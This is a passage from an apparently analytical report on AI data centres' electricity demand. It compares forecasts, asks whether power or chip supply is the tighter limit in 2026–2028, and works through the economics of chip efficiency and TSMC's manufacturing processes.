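The IEA publishes four cases, which vary in how quickly people adopt AI, how efficient it becomes and how easily companies can build. Their forecasts range from 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030 and from 942 to 1,637 TWh in 2035. The range for 2030 looks too narrow, because Gartner's forecast is about 20% above its upper end. The IEA justifies the range by pointing to shortages of equipment and grid connections, which it expects to limit growth even in the fastest case until the end of the decade.

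### Counting planned projects

EPRI starts from lists of data centres that developers are building or planning. In its low scenario, most of the projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning are running by 2030. The middle scenario includes all projects under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. The high scenario raises the last two shares to 100% and 30%. Those shares are judgements, and they account for the whole difference between the low scenario, in which data centres use 9% of American electricity, and the high scenario, in which they use 17%.

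Requests for grid connections overstate future demand, so forecasts need to discount them. In Texas, large customers, most of them data centres, were waiting for 63 GW of connections in December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's highest demand ever is 85 GW. A developer can apply in several places before choosing where to build, so adding up the utilities' lists can count the same data centre several times. Some other projects never find a tenant or the money to build.

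Forecasts based on announced projects can be too high even if the projects are built. EPRI warns that data centres take several years to fill with equipment and that their highest demand is typically well below the announced figure.

Utilities' own forecasts appear to contain some of this inflation. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) reports that American utilities expect peak demand to grow by 166 GW by 2030, with data centres accounting for about 55% of that growth, or 91 GW. The data centre share alone is nearly twice the growth in installed data centre capacity that the IEA expects in the United States. Overestimates are expensive because utilities build for the demand they forecast. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that utilities' five-year spending plans grew by 20% in a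 year.

Project lists can also be too short. Developers can build a large site in under two years, so some of the data centres that will be running in 2030 aren't on any list yet. Shipment models can underestimate growth in new locations. Developers have proposed almost 10 GW in the Middle East, but the IEA expects the region's capacity to grow only from 0.4 to 0.7 GW by 2030. Its model assigns servers to regions partly by current market size, which is a poor guide for a region building its first very large sites.

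### Extending past growth

The simplest way to forecast AI's electricity use is to extend a trend. EPRI and Epoch AI did this to forecast that the largest training run would need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Ostrovsky applies the same method to the whole United States, writing that AI data centres there could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. For comparison, American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

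Forecasts depend heavily on which trend the forecaster chooses. Ostrovsky reports that the power requirements of data centres have roughly doubled every year. If the world's 30 GW doubled every year, it would reach 960 GW by the end of 2030, so the 100 GW forecast must be based on much slower growth. *Europe 2031* forecasts that the United States will have a little under 70% of the world's AI capacity in 2031. At 70%, 100 GW in the United States would mean about 140 GW worldwide, a third of the AI Futures Project's figure.

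Exponential trends are most misleading when growth is about to slow. In *Europe 2031*, annual growth in AI compute falls from a factor of 3.4 in the past to 2.2 now and 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest layers of a chip. But a forecaster who expects a slowdown has to decide when it will start, and being wrong by a year changes the forecast a great deal, because one more year of growth at a factor of 2.2 adds more capacity than all previous years combined.

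### An economic model

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI computing industry to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which climate researchers use to study how economies, energy supplies and land use affect one another. The model finds prices at which supply matches demand in each market. Kim and colleagues work out AI's electricity use by multiplying the number of calculations by the energy each one takes.

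The number of AI calculations grows as Americans become richer and shrinks if computing becomes more expensive. In the baseline scenario, a 1% rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 2.5%, and the energy used per calculation never falls. American AI then uses about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, around 10% of the country's electricity.

Kim and colleagues then model improvements in hardware. In their slow scenario, performance rises by 11% a year, or about 180% a decade, and electricity demand falls moderately below the baseline. In their rapid scenario, performance rises by 34% a year until 2035, doubling every 2.34 years. Demand then falls so far that they call the result implausible and treat it only as a stress test. Once the improvement stops in 2035, rising incomes push demand up again.

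The rapid scenario is the one with realistic efficiency gains. Pilz and colleagues measured the same 34% a year in AI supercomputers, and Epoch AI estimates about 40% for chips. The scenario looks implausible because the model's demand for computing grows so slowly. With energy per calculation fixed, the baseline's growth from 420 to 830 TWh means that AI computing only doubles between 2030 and 2050. The world's actual capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026.

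The starting level is also doubtful. The model is supposed to cover only AI, but its 420 TWh for 2030 nearly equals the IEA's forecast for all American data centres.

The study is more useful for showing which assumptions matter over several decades. Raising the income response from 2.5 to 3.5 increases mid-century demand by about 150%, to roughly 2,100 TWh. Varying the price response changes demand by no more than 5%, and Kim and colleagues conclude that higher prices would do little to restrain it.

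However, the runs that tested the price response held energy per calculation fixed, so computing never became much cheaper. The result is some evidence about the effect of a tax on electricity, but very little about the rebound effect.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI's power use have mostly been too low. Dean's supplement to *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that AI data centres would need 15 GW at the end of that year and 29 GW at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was already 30 GW.

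Both figures measure the power capacity that AI chips require worldwide, including the rest of the data centre, rather than average consumption. But Epoch AI allows more for overhead. Its method gives 1.75 kW for each H100, while Dean's figure for 2023 was 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI also includes chips that manufacturers had sold but customers hadn't yet installed.

Dean's forecast of the number of chips was good. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents, and about 16 million were probably operating. But he wrongly expected each one to need only 0.75 kW by 2025. OpenAI's disclosures imply 1.09 kW before cooling, or about 1.3 kW with it. At 1.3 kW each, Dean's 18 million chips would have needed 23 GW, so on a fair comparison his forecast was about a third too low, rather than half.

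Other forecasters have also raised their forecasts. ITU's 2025 report forecast about 21 GW for that year. EPRI's latest projections for American data centres are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that the world's data centres would use 980 TWh in 2030, and seven months later it raised this to over 1,200 TWh. Its estimate for 2025 barely changed, so the increase came from faster expected growth after 2025. The IEA, by contrast, has barely changed its 2030 forecast, and consumption in 2025 grew as it had projected.

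Over a longer period, the famous errors have been overestimates. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, two American energy researchers, have argued for years that forecasts of computing's electricity use tend to be far too high. Forecasters assumed that electricity use would follow the growth in internet traffic or computing, as in the 1999 forecast for the internet. In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues estimated that data centres' worldwide electricity use had risen only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, while their computing work had grown more than sixfold. Kim and colleagues cite that paper and a 2025 guide by Koomey among the studies arguing that demand may remain manageable in the near term.

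Koomey and Masanet were right about the 2010s, but some of the savings that kept consumption flat can't happen again. Companies closed inefficient server rooms and moved their work to large data centres, which need much less cooling and keep their machines busier. The IEA's data show that little of the cooling saving remains. The largest operators' data centres have an average PUE of 1.13, compared with 1.49 for rented space and 1.89 for companies' own server rooms. If every data centre had matched the largest operators in 2025, the world would have saved about 87 TWh. Data centre consumption grew by 69 TWh that year, so the saving would have offset about 15 months of growth at that rate.

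A forecast that the plateau would continue also turned out to be wrong. A 2016 Berkeley Lab report, whose authors included Koomey and Masanet, projected nearly flat demand from American data centres. In December 2024, the lab reported that their electricity use had tripled over the past decade.

Their criticism still applies to anyone who adds up connection requests or extends a doubling trend many years ahead. It applies less to forecasts that start from chips already on order, because these are calculated from the number of machines and the power they draw, and already include improvements in efficiency.

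## Is electricity or the supply of chips the tighter limit?

Forecasters who count chip orders assume that buyers will find power for the chips. Those who count planned sites assume that developers will find chips to fill them. Only the scarcer of the two sets how much computing gets done:

chips running = the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

A company is power-limited if one more gigawatt would add more compute than one more batch of chips, and chip-limited if the chips would add more. A company with 100,000 H100s needs 140 MW to run them all. If its site supplies only 100 MW, it can run 71,000 of them. Another 10 MW would let it run 7,100 more, while another 10,000 chips would add no compute. With 200 MW, the company would have spare power and would need more chips to add compute.

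One site can be limited by power while the industry is limited by the supply of chips, because chips that one site can't power can go to another. Meta's engineers called power the tighter limit, but they were planning a cluster within a fixed 150 MW.

### Electricity's share of the cost

The cost of running a chip for an hour has two main parts:

hardware cost per hour = price of the chip and its share of the server ÷ hours of use

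electricity cost per hour = power per chip × price per kWh

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts the average draw of a server with eight H100s at 7.3 kW, or 0.91 kW per chip. Adding the Berkeley Lab's average for cooling and power conversion raises that to 1.04 kW. If the chip and its share of the server cost $30,000 and last five years, the hardware costs 68 cents an hour. Newkirk and colleagues give the market rent for an H100 as $2.40 an hour.

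| Price of electricity | Electricity per chip-hour | Share of hardware plus electricity | Share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 cents per kWh (grid, Houston) | 5.7 cents | 8% | 2% |
| 18.5 cents (grid, southeastern California) | 19 cents | 22% | 8% |
| 27 cents (off-grid solar, West Texas) | 28 cents | 29% | 12% |

The true share lies between the last two columns, because the third column leaves out what an owner pays for buildings, networks, staff and loans, while the rent includes a profit. Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW training network gives a similar result for newer chips. Five years of electricity at full power would cost $24 billion at Houston's price, a tenth of the $240 billion for the buildings and racks.

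Doubling Houston's electricity price would add less than 6 cents to the cost of running a chip for an hour, which rents for $2.40. If the chip has no power, its owner loses the whole $2.40. An owner with idle chips could pay up to $2.30 per kWh before it made sense to leave them off, which is 12 to 42 times the grid prices in the table. High electricity prices therefore hardly slow the building of data centres, but it stops where there is no electricity to buy.

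The same reasoning applies to building a power station. According to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, a plant for a site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion. They calculate that selling access to a leading model can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to cover the cost of the plant in 20 days. Couch's estimate of energy per dollar implies about the same revenue. Both figures cover only chips that serve paying customers, and AI companies use many of their chips for research. Even at a fifth of that revenue, three months of sales would cover the cost of the plant.

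### The case that power is manageable

Ostrovsky expects American power supply to keep up, mainly because someone will probably find a way to provide power if buyers will pay almost any price for it. Four of Ostrovsky's colleagues at Epoch AI had already argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 newsletter, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

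On-site gas generators are the quickest large source of power. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues were tracking 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter.

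Many of the orders are for piston engines and fuel cells, which avoid the long wait for large turbines. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 MW each. They total over 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of computing equipment, because a site without a grid connection needs spare engines and has to power its own cooling.

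Companies also now accept less reliable power. Data centres traditionally aimed to have power 99.999% of the time, which would be prohibitively expensive with a private power station. Many of Meta's AI sites now aim for 99% and have no backup generators, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026).

Solar panels with batteries are another option. Today's batteries usually run down after a few hours, so a site that relies on them has to buy enough panels and storage to get through its longest cloudy spell.

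### Making room on the existing grid

Utilities build power stations and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of that equipment is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that uses less power in those hours can connect without adding to the peak. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the American grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%.

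That cut equals 22 hours at full power, which the site could spread over more hours by turning down only some of its machines. At $2.40 per chip per hour, the cut would cost the owner about $53 per chip per year, whereas waiting a year for a connection would cost $21,000 per chip.

Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mother Jones (2025) that flexible data centres could use more power than all 94 American nuclear reactors supply. He had a stake in the idea because he was launching a company to promote flexible demand.

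The 76 GW is a national total, and a site can use its share only if the local lines can carry it. The owner must also cut the site's demand when the grid operator asks, perhaps for several hours on consecutive hot days. As Ostrovsky points out, data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Texas has started on a small scale. By May 2026, regulators there had approved two data centres that take power directly from existing plants, provided the plants can return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes of an order. The data centres must then cut their use or switch to backup power.

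### Why new power arrives late

The grid has little room for data centres that won't reduce their use at peak times. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American "headroom", the supply left after meeting peak demand and keeping the required reserve, to turn negative by 2027. Their forecast is compatible with the Duke estimate because headroom is calculated as if every data centre ran at full power during the peak.

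New power stations make room for less new demand than their size suggests, because planners credit each one only with the output they can count on when supply is tightest. Solar gets little credit because all the panels in a region stop producing at about the same time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add over 20 GW of solar and over 20 GW of batteries a year, but only about 15 GW of credited capacity from all sources together. They expect less than 10 GW a year of new gas plants in 2026 and 2027.

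New gas plants are delayed because manufacturers can't keep up with orders. The IEA reports that turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for turbines and large transformers at three to four years, compared with the usual 18 months. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) gives five to seven years for turbines. The shorter estimate may be more accurate for buyers who shop around, since failed projects have begun to resell their turbines.

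Higher prices haven't brought much new supply either. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure power stations for future years. Its forecast of demand for 2028–29 rose by about 2 GW, but its July 2026 auction attracted only 525 MW of new resources. Crosier and colleagues explain that investors hesitate because a plant takes years to build, the data centres it would serve may never open, and each new plant lowers the price that its owner's other plants receive.

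In one model of the Texas market, the wholesale price doubles from 3 to 6 cents per kWh over ten years if nobody builds new supply. That increase would add only about 3 cents to the hourly cost of an H100. Households and ordinary businesses would cut their use long before an AI company did.

On-site power also faces delays. Despite the 75 GW of orders, Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of American computing equipment to be running on it by the end of 2026. Lenders want a signed customer, customers want a believable schedule, and developers can't offer that schedule until they have money for equipment deposits. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a single pollutant also has to pass a full federal air-quality review, which can add years. xAI got around a stricter local authority by putting the power plant for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, which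 let turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. Two other projects, Oracle's Jupiter and a Nebius site in New Jersey, switched to fuel cells after permit delays.

The IEA is more sceptical of on-site gas than SemiAnalysis, where Holbrook and Eliahou Ontiveros work. It doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for large numbers of data centres, and it expects 15 to 27 GW to be running by 2030. It also estimates that sites need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than their demand, to allow for spares. On that estimate, the 75 GW of equipment that companies have ordered could serve 44 to 58 GW of demand, so the IEA's forecast implies that much of it will arrive late or never run. However, the IEA's report came out before many of those orders, and the truth is probably somewhere between its view and SemiAnalysis's.

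Local opposition can also stop a project that has money and equipment. The IEA reports growing resistance from communities worried about electricity bills and the environment. Some of those worries are justified. Ostrovsky cites measurements showing that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed its turbines.

### What a faster connection is worth

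Newkirk and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of these delays. For 4,317 locations across the continental United States, they designed the cheapest power supply for a training site with 100,000 H100s and a peak load of about 131 MW. They compared a grid connection, a private gas plant with diesel backup, and two kinds of solar and battery system, one that converts its output to alternating current (AC), like the grid, and one that delivers direct current (DC), which panels produce and chips use. The off-grid systems had to meet the site's full demand in at least 99% of hours.

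The researchers then added the cost of waiting:

adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + operation + rent lost while waiting) ÷ energy delivered

They discounted all of these amounts to present value. They assumed that solar takes two years to build, gas about four, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the state. They also counted a cost of $2.40 for every hour each chip waits.

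The grid was usually cheapest if the wait was ignored. With the wait included, solar with direct current was cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in 15%. In a more optimistic case where gas plants take three years, solar was cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

Delaying a 100,000-chip site by a year costs $2.1 billion in lost rent. The site uses about 0.9 TWh a year, so paying an extra 20 cents per kWh costs roughly $180 million a year. The rent from starting a year sooner would therefore cover that extra cost for more than eleven years, before discounting.

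The calculation probably overstates the loss, because a company that expects a delay can buy its chips later or run them somewhere else. If it avoided the 68 cents an hour of hardware cost, each hour of waiting would cost $1.72. In the median location, solar beats the grid only if an hour is worth more than $1.61, so it would do so in little more than half the country. If chips are the scarcer input, they will run at another site during the delay, and the industry will lose almost no compute.

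The solar result also raises practical doubts. The researchers assume that companies can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay, and that suppliers can deliver large direct-current systems, some parts of which aren't yet on the market. They took their grid waiting times from power stations' applications because they had no comparable record for data centres. They also left out piston engines, which many companies are buying. The finding that speed matters more than the price of energy is much better supported than the claim that solar is the best way to get power quickly.

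### The shortage of chips

While developers were looking for power in 2026, chip manufacturers were turning away orders. Most of the demand falls on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI processors. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that he had asked his customers' customers about power for their data centres. According to his account, quoted in Stratechery, they told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier. Wei has an interest in saying that customers want more of his product, but TSMC's production lines provide independent evidence.

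*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) explains how several companies came to need the same production lines at once. Nvidia's Rubin chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, as do many of the ordinary processors and network chips used alongside them. Phone and computer makers were previously the main customers for this process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

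TSMC can't quickly add capacity because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free area where the machines stand. It can get more wafers from existing lines or move some steps to other fabs, but Chiam and colleagues don't expect it to meet demand before 2028. Wei has said that a new fab takes two to three years to build, according to t.media.

Taking capacity from phones would increase the supply of AI chips a little. If TSMC switched a quarter of its 3-nanometre phone wafers to AI in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. At 2.7 kW each, the average in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, they would need 1.9 GW. On the same figures, making enough chips to use a gigawatt takes nearly 60,000 wafers, or about 5% of the 1.28 million 3-nanometre wafers that Epoch AI estimates TSMC made in 2025.

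Those chips would also need memory, which is scarce as well. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. This memory takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the newest type takes nearly four times as much. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of phones and computers would free ordinary memory equal to almost 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. But because high-bandwidth memory needs more area, the same wafers would supply only about a quarter of that demand. Manufacturers also have less reason than before to switch to high-bandwidth memory, because the shortage has made ordinary memory just as profitable.

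Packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, was the worst bottleneck in earlier years. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage was easing, but in July Wei still called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The industry news site DigiTimes reported in September that TSMC was still short of capacity for packaging and for its 3- and 2-nanometre processes (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

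TSMC can expand packaging faster than wafer production. Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Other companies, including Intel and Amkor, can do some of the packaging. TSMC also has little reason to build packaging lines for processors it can't make.

### The electricity that fabs use

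Fabs also need a steady supply of electricity. The first phase of TSMC's factory in Arizona draws 200 MW, according to Works in Progress, which is as much as a large AI data centre drew a few years ago. Most of the company's fabs are in Taiwan, where it uses close to a tenth of all electricity. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, much of it as liquefied natural gas, so a blocked shipping route could reduce the world's supply of chips.

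A shortage of power at a fab reduces the supply of compute far more than the same shortage at a data centre. Suppose a 200 MW fab finishes 20,000 wafers a month, using 7.3 MWh per wafer. Making the 60,000 wafers needed for a gigawatt of data centre capacity would then take about 0.4 TWh. The finished chips and their cooling would use that much in 18 days, but they can run for years. This estimate excludes the electricity used to make memory and package the chips.

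A power cut also does longer-lasting harm to a fab than to a data centre. A data centre can resume work from a saved copy when the power returns, but a sudden outage at a fab can ruin wafers that have been in production for months. If Taiwan had to ration electricity, protecting its fabs would therefore preserve much more compute than protecting its data centres.

### Where each limit applies

Worldwide, chips are the tighter limit in 2026 and probably in 2027. Companies are competing for every wafer, and they would have little reason to do so if they generally lacked power, because chips lose value in storage. This evidence isn't conclusive, since companies order chips before they know whether a site will be ready. Rising rents for AI chips don't settle the question either, because the rent also covers power.

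Some researchers disagree. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the Washington think tank CSIS calls electricity the most binding constraint on American compute. But CSIS assumes this and doesn't compare the supply of electricity with that of wafers or memory.

Power is already the tighter limit in some places. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts data centres' electricity demand in 2030 as a share of each region's generation. The share approaches 50% in Ireland, exceeds 25% in Oregon and is 20 to 30% in Virginia, but stays below 10% in Texas, Japan and Australia. These figures don't reflect how long a new site has to wait for a grid connection, so getting power may be difficult even in Texas.

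In China, the supply of chips is the tighter limit. China added 434 GW of wind and solar power in 2025, according to the blog Tech Trenches, while the United States added 53 GW of large power stations and storage of all kinds. Wind and solar farms produce much less than their rated power on average, but the difference between the two countries is still very large. American export controls restrict the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, so most of them would benefit more from additional chips than from additional electricity.

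In the United States, electricity could become the tighter limit around 2028, when new fabs should begin to relieve the shortage of chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power plants to supply well over half of the new American data centres from then on, because the grid can't grow fast enough. If those plants are late, finished chips will sit unused until there is electricity for them or go to other countries. If the memory shortage outlasts 2027, some of the new power plants will be ready before there are chips to use their power.

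## How does a shortage of power change which chips are made?

Chips are scarcer than electricity worldwide in 2026, but some sites already use all the power they can get. The owner of a full site can do more computing only by getting more work out of each joule:

output = power × work per joule

Work per joule is FLOP per joule after allowing for utilisation and overhead. By definition, a data centre's rate of work is its power multiplied by its work per joule. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* turns this into a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. The rule works as a forecast only where power is the limit.

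### What efficiency is worth

Suppose a site is full of H100s that again cost $30,000 each and rent for $2.40 an hour. Each one brings in about $105,000 over five years. A new chip that draws the same power and does 30% more work would bring in another $31,500. The building, the grid connection and the electricity cost the same either way, so the owner could pay up to $61,500 for the new chip, about twice the price of an H100, and be no worse off.

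The premium is smaller if the new chip achieves the same 30% gain in work per joule by running at the old speed on 23% less power. The site then has room for 30% more chips. It earns the same extra $31,500 for each H100 it would otherwise have held, but the owner has to buy 1.3 new chips in place of each H100. Each new chip is therefore worth at most $47,300, a premium of $17,300. At a site with spare power, the same chip would save only about $580 of electricity over five years at Houston's prices, so its efficiency is worth about thirty times more at a site whose power connection is full.

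These premiums are upper limits. Chips rent for less as they age, and if the rent fell by 20% a year, the $31,500 would shrink to $21,200. The rent for a given amount of work would also fall once many sites had the better chip. Even so, the premium gives chip designers a strong reason to compete on efficiency. According to Epoch AI's study of the plans of Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell.

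### Replacing chips that still work

An owner with spare power has no reason to scrap an H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour and uses 6 cents of electricity. At a full site, though, the old chip takes up power that a better one could use. The owner can compare the cost of replacing it with the extra rent:

payback in hours = (price of new hardware − resale value of old) ÷ (extra work × rent per hour)

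If an old chip has no resale value, replacing it with a $30,000 chip that does 30% more work using the same power takes $30,000 ÷ (0.3 × $2.40), or 41,700 hours, to pay back. That is nearly five years, too long to be worthwhile.

Replacing chips can pay off when the new ones do much more work with the same power. In Meta's projection, GB200s do 1.9 times the work of H100s within the same 150 MW, and the site needs 0.8 of a GB200 for each H100 it replaces. At $40,000 per GB200, the price Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's similar B300, replacing each H100 costs $32,000 and brings in an extra $2.16 an hour. The owner recovers the cost in about 20 months, or 14 if it can sell each H100 for $10,000 to someone who has power for it.

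If the rent for H100-level work halved, the payback period would double to 40 months. The newer racks also need liquid cooling, and closing an air-cooled hall for three months to install it would cost $5,300 in lost rent per H100, plus the cost of the building work. Even so, hardware efficiency usually improves by 40% a year, which doubles it in about two years, so the owner of a full site could have good reason to replace chips before the end of their five-year life. Power-limited sites would then order more chips than you would expect from their growth in power.

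### Trading wafers for watts

Owners can also raise work per joule by running the same chips more slowly. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a tiny amount of capacitance, which takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage. Multiplying that energy by the number of switches per second gives the chip's dynamic power:

dynamic power ∝ voltage² × frequency

Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so engineers usually lower voltage and clock speed together. Cutting both by 20% reduces power to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original level, while the chip still does 80% of the work. Work per joule therefore rises by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.512, or 1.56. Matching the original output takes 25% more chips, but the larger set uses 36% less power in total than the original chips did.

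The owner of a full site would more likely use the saved power to run extra chips. The original power supply could run 1.95 times as many chips at the lower setting, and together they would produce 1.56 times the output. So a shortage of power can increase the demand for wafers.

The approximation overstates the gain, mainly because it covers only the chip. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server uses 0.53 watts for every watt the AI chips use. If the rest of the server keeps drawing the same power when the chips slow down, most of the gain disappears. The last column of the table assumes that it does, and that the power used by switches and cooling scales with the power of the servers.

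| After cutting voltage and frequency by 20% | Chip alone | Chip and its share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Work per chip | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Power per chip | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Work per joule | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| Chips needed for the same output | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Chips the same power can run | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| Output from the same power | 1.56 | 1.17 |

On the figures for the chips alone, the owner would spend an extra $28,600 for each original chip and earn $59,100 more over five years. With the rest of the site included, the owner would spend $14,000 to earn $18,400, and would lose money if rents fell by 20% a year.

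The formula also leaves out leakage, the current that passes through transistors even when they aren't switching. A slower chip leaks for longer during each calculation. There is also a limit to how far voltage can fall. Until the mid-2000s, each generation of smaller transistors ran at a lower voltage, a pattern called Dennard scaling. CSIS explains that this pattern faltered because further cuts caused unacceptable leakage, noise and unreliability. Close to the minimum voltage, transistors slow sharply as voltage falls, so a 20% cut in voltage may require a much larger cut in frequency.

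The formula overstates the loss of output during decoding, when the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory. Slowing them by 20% then reduces output by much less than 20%, as long as the memory keeps its full speed.

Manufacturers can't currently supply the extra chips on a large scale. Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, reports that C.C. Wei of TSMC told an audience of customers and equipment makers that the company had no wafers to spare, and blamed a shortage of chipmaking machines. As long as wafers are scarce, a power-limited company can get the extra chips it needs to run at lower speeds only by outbidding a buyer who would run them at full speed.

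### What each change in manufacturing saves

A better manufacturing process can raise work per joule without slowing the chip. According to TSMC's website, its A14 process, due in 2028, offers up to 15% more speed at the same power, or up to 30% less power at the same speed, compared with N2, the 2-nanometre process that entered production in 2025. At the higher speed, a site already using all its available power would get 15% more output from the same number of chips. At the lower power, it could get 43% more output, but it would need 43% more chips. A14 also fits over 20% more logic into the same area, so 43% more chips would take only about 19% more silicon.

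The table converts the manufacturers' figures to work per joule. The process figures assume the same speed as before.

| Change | Compared with | Manufacturer's figure | Work per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2P, an improved 2-nanometre process | N3E, a 3-nanometre process | 36% less power | 1.56 times |
| N2U, due in 2028 | N2P | 8 to 10% less power | 1.09 to 1.11 times |
| A16, with power lines on the back | N2P | 15 to 20% less power | 1.18 to 1.25 times |
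| A14, due in 2028 | N2 | 25 to 30% less power | 1.33 to 1.43 times |
| Optical link inside the package | Plug-in link on the circuit board | Twice the power efficiency | 2 times, for the link only |
| 8-bit arithmetic on an H100 | 16-bit arithmetic | Twice the peak speed | 2 times, at peak |

**Smaller transistors.** The range for A14 comes from a talk by Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, summarised in *Dr. Y.J. Mii on TSMC Technology Leadership in 2026* (Nenni, 2026). It works out to 10 to 13% a year over the three years between N2 and A14. AI hardware as a whole has been improving by about 40% a year, so if that pace continues, the new process will account for only about a third of the gain. The rest will have to come from better circuit designs, closer packaging and simpler arithmetic. The process figures apply only to the logic, and newer transistors don't directly improve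 the memory stacks beside it.

TSMC's A16 process moves a chip's power wires to the back of the silicon, where they can be thicker and more direct, and leaves the front for signals. Chips have traditionally carried both in the same layers of wiring, above the transistors. The power wires there take up space and lose some voltage along the way, so designers set the supply voltage higher than the transistors need. Power rises with the square of voltage, so a 5% margin raises power use by about 10%. TSMC aims to have A16 ready for production in 2026, according to its website, and Epoch AI expects the first Nvidia chips to use it, called Feynman, in 2028. TSMC (2026) has also announced A12, a version of A14 with power wires on the back, for 2029.

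**Stacked chips.** The energy needed to move data grows in proportion to the distance, so stacking one die on another can save a good deal of energy. TSMC plans to stack A14 dies from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections in a given area as its stacked 2-nanometre dies will have, but it gives no figure for the energy saved. Stacking logic on logic also concentrates heat, because both layers must lose it through the same surface, and that can force the chip to run more slowly.

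TSMC is also making its packages wider. It plans a package with about ten large processor dies and 20 memory stacks for 2028, and a wafer-sized system for 2029. A year earlier, TSMC (2025) had scheduled the wafer-sized system for 2027, so these dates can slip.

Optical links carry data between racks as light in glass fibres. The modules that convert electrical signals to light usually plug into the edge of a circuit board, and sending fast signals across the board to them takes power. TSMC is starting production of a converter that sits inside the chip's package, which it says is twice as power-efficient and cuts the delay to a tenth. Network switches and other equipment outside the servers use only about 9% of a site's peak power, so even halving that would save less than 5% of the total. The saving would be larger if light also replaced the copper wires inside the racks.

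**Lower precision.** A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, and the chip moves half as many bits. The B300's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is 13.5 quadrillion operations a second, about 2.7 times its 8-bit speed. Lower precision raises output per wafer and per joule, so it helps whether chips or power are scarce. However, it also increases rounding error, which harms training more than inference.

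An inference chip designed only for prefill (reading the prompt) or only for decoding (generating the response) doesn't have to power hardware meant for the other stage. Huawei makes two versions of its Ascend 950 with the same processor dies. The 950PR, for reading prompts, moves 1.6 TB of data a second to and from memory, and the 950DT, for work that depends more on memory, moves 4 TB. But Huawei probably did this because fast memory was scarce, according to Epoch AI, and there is no figure for the energy it saves. Some of the advantage would disappear if a change in demand left one type idle.

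### What TSMC has said about energy

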